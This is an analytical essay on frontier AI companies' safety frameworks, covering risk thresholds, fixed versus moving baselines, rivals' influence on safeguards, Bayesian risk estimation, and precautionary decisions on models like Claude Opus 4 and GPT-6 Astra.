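OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while Anthropic in 2024 measured it against the online resources of 2023. A model might therefore show slightly more uplift under OpenAI's rules than under Anthropic's. Both comparisons are difficult because volunteers today know things they learned after the baseline year, and it is hard to limit them to that year's internet. Anthropic says its own comparison is hard to make in practice.

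Amazon and Microsoft instead measure against whatever is available now. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this could lead to "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk but none adds enough to cross a threshold. Suppose an amateur's chance of making a weapon starts at 1 per cent, and a company must act if its model raises this by at least 2 percentage points. Ten models come out one after another, and each raises the chance by 1.5 points. No company has to act under a moving baseline, even though the chance rises to 16 per cent. If the baseline is fixed at 1 per cent, the second model crosses the threshold because it takes the chance to 4 per cent, 3 points above the start.

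Opponents of a fixed baseline reply that it penalises careful firms, which lose customers by withholding a model even when a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. The Forum says developers may be unable to sustain fixed standards unless the whole industry adopts them. It adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a baseline fixed in 2023 would not reflect.

These arguments are partly about different decisions. Risk creep is mainly a reason to measure danger against a fixed point, so that a company notices when the total risk has become large. The reply is about what one company should do once the total is large and its rivals won't act. A company could measure against a 2023 baseline and still consider its rivals when choosing safeguards, as Anthropic did in 2024. Anthropic said it kept the 2023 baseline to understand how much risk current models were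 creating. In a footnote, it also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without comparable ones, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

OpenAI and Google have similar exceptions, according to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company has released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than its competitor. Google's conditions were looser. It said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It also said it might adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".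 That is a weak test for rare disasters, because a model could make an attack considerably more likely and years could still pass without one.

All three firms measured biological danger against a world with little or no modern AI, and all allowed their rivals' conduct to influence their safeguards. They differed mainly in how much they had to prove before relaxing those safeguards. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. This might prevent standards from gradually declining, but it gives developers no reason to exceed the baseline, which may already be too low.

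### What has changed since

Anthropic has changed the most. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped its unilateral commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone, because if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A footnote previously made an exception for this situation. The concern is now the basis of the policy, although Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen.

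The new policy is not weaker in every respect. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. It must publish a report every three to six months on the absolute level of risk that remains after safeguards. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an outside trust must approve the report. Anthropic has also clarified that it remains free to pause, though this is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

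Some of the thresholds have become harder to reach. In 2024 a model would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Now it must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress must double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level threshold. Anthropic says its latest revision follows the relevant threat more closely. That may be true, since a model that can replace a junior employee would not obviously cause a catastrophe. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic also moved the threshold because its models were about to cross it.

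The wording has come closer to Google DeepMind's, whose version 3.0 sets a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind has moved away from pure capability thresholds. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that could significantly help a low-resourced actor, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 refers to additional expected harm, which is closer to a risk threshold. Another of its thresholds applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". The company would discover this only after it had happened, and so would lose much of the preparation time that the Forum gave as a reason for setting thresholds early.

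OpenAI, by contrast, began calling its levels capability thresholds in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which had replaced the beta by May 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company cut the levels to two and moved persuasion out of the framework. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

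Some of the remaining agreement comes from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators in California and the EU, covers harmful manipulation even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework. Anthropic's voluntary policy still has no cyber threshold, but the company also plans to use separate documents where the law requires more than that policy does.

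On balance, the three firms agree more than they did in February 2025 about AI that helps amateurs make weapons and about full automation of AI research. They also agree more on how far one company's safeguards may depend on its rivals, but because Anthropic gave up a stricter commitment and moved towards Google's existing position.

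## How the brief was used and what remains disputed

The brief has had little visible use outside the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's later papers link to it and repeat its four kinds of threshold, and the Forum's May 2025 brief on biology keeps the same broad definition of a threshold. No outside review of the February brief seems to exist, and two detailed outside studies of thresholds draw on other Forum papers instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites the November 2024 brief, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the June 2025 report. There is no good evidence that the February brief changed any company's framework or any law.

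Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, took part in the consultations for *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, dated the same month as the brief. Participants did not necessarily endorse the paper's recommendations, which are more demanding of developers than the Forum's. The paper was not a response to the brief, but it conflicts with parts of the brief's position, which many companies share.

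### Can anyone estimate the risk well enough to set a limit?

The Frontier Model Forum calls risk thresholds "currently challenging to implement", partly because of a lack of past incidents. Raman and colleagues accept much of this, writing that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. But they think this difficulty makes it all the more important that frontier model developers, not the firms that deploy the models, remain responsible for estimating the risk of catastrophic events. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

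They suggest that a company with poor estimates should leave a margin of safety. For example, if it plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it could set a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also suggest that a company should set stricter limits if it has considered only a few of the ways harm could occur, since it has probably missed some.

The thresholds they recommend, however, contain no probabilities. For CBRN weapons, the threshold is a model that is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals, and they define "substantial" only as greater than detectable. Their example of how to add numbers uses the placeholders x, y and z per cent. They say they chose conservative levels because reliable risk estimates are missing. This is a cautious capability threshold, so on biology they differ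 from the Forum in practice mostly on how early to act.

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to produce the missing numbers for cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the factors that lead to a harm. Each factor, called a node, has a few possible states and a probability for each. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. Once someone has filled in the probabilities, software can calculate the chance of the harm and recalculate it when new evidence arrives.

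Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal passwords, data or money. A very small network might have three nodes: whether the message is skilled or crude, whether it gets past the email filter, and whether the employee clicks on it. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated, AI-targeted messages had a click-through rate of 54 per cent, about the same as for human experts, against 12 per cent for traditional phishing. Suppose, using invented figures for the rest, that half of all messages are skilled, and that the filter lets through 50 per cent of skilled messages and 20 per cent of crude ones. The chance that an employee clicks on any given message is then

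(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.54) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.12) = 0.147,

or about 15 per cent. If a new model makes 90 per cent of messages skilled, the chance rises to about 25 per cent. If defenders then install a filter that stops three-quarters of skilled messages, it falls to about 12 per cent. The calculation also works in reverse. With the original figures, if an employee has clicked on a message, there is a 92 per cent chance that it was a skilled one.

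A capability threshold would capture only the model's ability to write skilled messages. The network shows how much that ability matters given the filter. The Forum admits that capability thresholds can miss this sort of context.

Where data are scarce, experts supply the probabilities, and the method treats each opinion as equivalent to a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks half of skilled phishing messages get past the filter, and is confident enough for this to count as 20 observations. If a test then finds that 12 out of 80 get through, the new estimate, in the simplest version, is (10 + 12) ÷ (20 + 80), or 22 per cent. Data on phishing can soon outweigh the expert's opinion, but there would be almost no data to add for an engineered pandemic, so the network's estimates would mostly reflect what the experts already believed. The network would still show which assumptions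 mattered most.

So far the method has yielded illustrative networks and a list of things to measure. Jackson and colleagues give no risk estimate for a real model and no numerical limit. They say that there is no standard method yet for turning a model's test results into probabilities, and that industry reports, an important source of data, may exaggerate threats to sell products. Even good data can be hard to interpret. Recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025, but the total doesn't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

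They suggest giving a network only the information available before a known incident and checking whether it predicts the incident, which could help settle the dispute. One candidate is a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A prediction published in advance would be more convincing, since a researcher who knows what happened can adjust the network until it fits. More than a million phishing attacks are recorded each quarter, so forecasters could find out fairly quickly whether their networks work for phishing, but mass-casualty biological attacks are too rare for this.

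The Forum's scepticism therefore seems justified for biology but too broad for cyber. Even so, success with phishing would not show that the method works for the rare, severe cyberattacks that most frameworks focus on.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Even with a perfect estimate of risk, a company would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Jackson and colleagues call this "a societal, not statistical, challenge". The Frontier Model Forum wants limits to follow a discussion among "stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle". Elsewhere, the brief lists developers, deployers and regulators as examples of actors in that lifecycle, but doesn't mention the people an attack would harm. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the June report discussed above, goes further and calls for inclusive public discussion. It lists acceptable trade-offs between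 risk and benefit among the areas the Forum's members are working on.

Developers have a reasonable case for choosing the level themselves for now. They know the most about their models and safeguards, and if they waited for governments to agree on a number, they might release several generations of models without one. They may also discover that an early limit was badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues, who are generally critical of the frameworks, accept that flexible commitments may be appropriate if a framework's main purpose is to help a company learn to manage new risks.

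The case against is that the company receives the revenue while most of the risk falls on other people, who did not choose it and have little influence over the company. Those people also differ in what they can tolerate. Raman and colleagues point out that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. They favour an arrangement in which governments set the level and developers have to show that their models stay below it.

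If companies are to choose the level, they should at least state it, but the study by Stelling and colleagues suggests that they mostly don't. Stelling's team at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 of the United Arab Emirates (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and NVIDIA (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8).

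The companies scored even lower on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta got 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and the other nine scored below 10. No company paired a size of harm with a probability. OpenAI, for instance, says how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe, but not what chance of that outcome it would accept. Almost all the companies scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept, although the Forum had called for a broad discussion and all six of its members were in the study.

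The overall scores deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded published documents, so a company with good internal practices and a short framework would score badly. Their criteria came from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which they describe as an aspirational benchmark, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Their ranking also differs from others. They put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch's scorecard gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since replaced. These problems matter less for the finding on risk tolerance, since anyone can check whether a framework states a probability.

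The law leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria, but they define and justify the level of risk they accept. California's SB 53 defines how large a catastrophe must be to count as one, but sets no limit on how likely one may be. Jackson and colleagues read it as requiring developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, though even on that reading developers choose the thresholds themselves.

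SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator can more easily check a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 100,000 than a promise to keep risk "acceptable", so the law may discourage companies from making the precise commitments that would make it useful.

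No experiment can determine how much risk people should accept, but a legislature or regulator could settle who decides by adopting a limit. The case for doing so seems stronger than the case for leaving the choice to companies permanently. However, a limit would work only for risks that someone can estimate. If nobody can calculate the risk, a statutory limit would mostly reward optimistic estimates. In the meantime, OpenAI and other companies that already define severe harm could publish the probability of such harm that they would tolerate. They wouldn't need a new estimation method, because they would only be stating what they are willing to accept.

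### When has a model crossed a threshold?

The brief left this question open, and companies have since had to answer it in practice. In three prominent cases, they acted before they were sure whether a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with CBRN weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, also as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capability.

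OpenAI resolved the third case within four weeks. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, as it reports in *Path to Astra* (2026). Under OpenAI's definition, quoted by Jackson and colleagues, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. "Many" is open to interpretation, but an evaluator can run such attacks on test systems and repeat them easily. This may be why OpenAI could replace a precaution with a finding so quickly. According to AFP, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, so the Critical rating did not rule out a release.

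The main argument for acting on "cannot rule out" is that a missed danger could kill many people, while unnecessary safeguards cost the company money and block some legitimate users. A rule that required proof would also reward careless testing, because a company that tested less thoroughly would find less evidence of danger. However, a company with weak tests may never be able to rule anything out, so it could end up applying safeguards to harmless models, and a "High" rating could come to mean little more than uncertainty. Raman and colleagues raise the related concern that if any detectable increase in ability counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look for small ones.

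In biology, even a careful experiment may not settle whether language models help novices. Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices in a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent (about 4 of 77) succeeded, against 6.6 per cent (about 5 of 76) of those without. The models seem not to have helped, but with so few successes, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, which would nearly double the success rate.

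Raman and colleagues describe two ways to judge a result like this. A company could check whether its best estimate of the uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. If the threshold were 5 points, the models in the trial would pass the first test and fail the second. Raman and colleagues say that when the interval overlaps the threshold, the company should run a larger study. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

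The trial used models from mid-2025, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI decided on their biology precautions. It is some evidence, though not strong, that those precautions were unnecessary, and much weaker evidence about the models released since. Its results came out seven months after the later of the two decisions. If laboratory trials take this long, a company will usually have to decide on a release without one, and taking precautions against risks it can't rule out then seems better than assuming the model is safe.

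A company that acts as a precaution still needs a rule for deciding when there is no longer cause for concern, and the frameworks are vague about this. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10 per cent or less for putting numbers in their capability thresholds. Magic, one of the exceptions, includes a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs in its cyber threshold. Several other companies have removed numbers from their frameworks. OpenAI suggested in its beta framework that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but dropped this in the second version. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI progress, but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates".

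The case of xAI is more troubling. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final version without the thresholds. The sequence doesn't establish why xAI removed them, and the draft was never binding. But a numerical threshold lets outsiders see when a model has crossed it, so a company about to release such a model may prefer not to have one.

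*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also warns that companies that choose their own measures may reach opposite verdicts on similar models. Raman and colleagues propose a useful standard, that different evaluators with the same access should reach the same verdict. Companies could try this now by setting a pass mark in advance and having two outside teams test the same model separately. If the teams disagreed, the threshold would need a clearer definition before anyone relied on it.

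The frameworks don't yet provide for this. No company scored above 25 per cent for letting outsiders vet or contribute to its test methods. All twelve scored zero for promising that outside evaluators could report their findings without interference.
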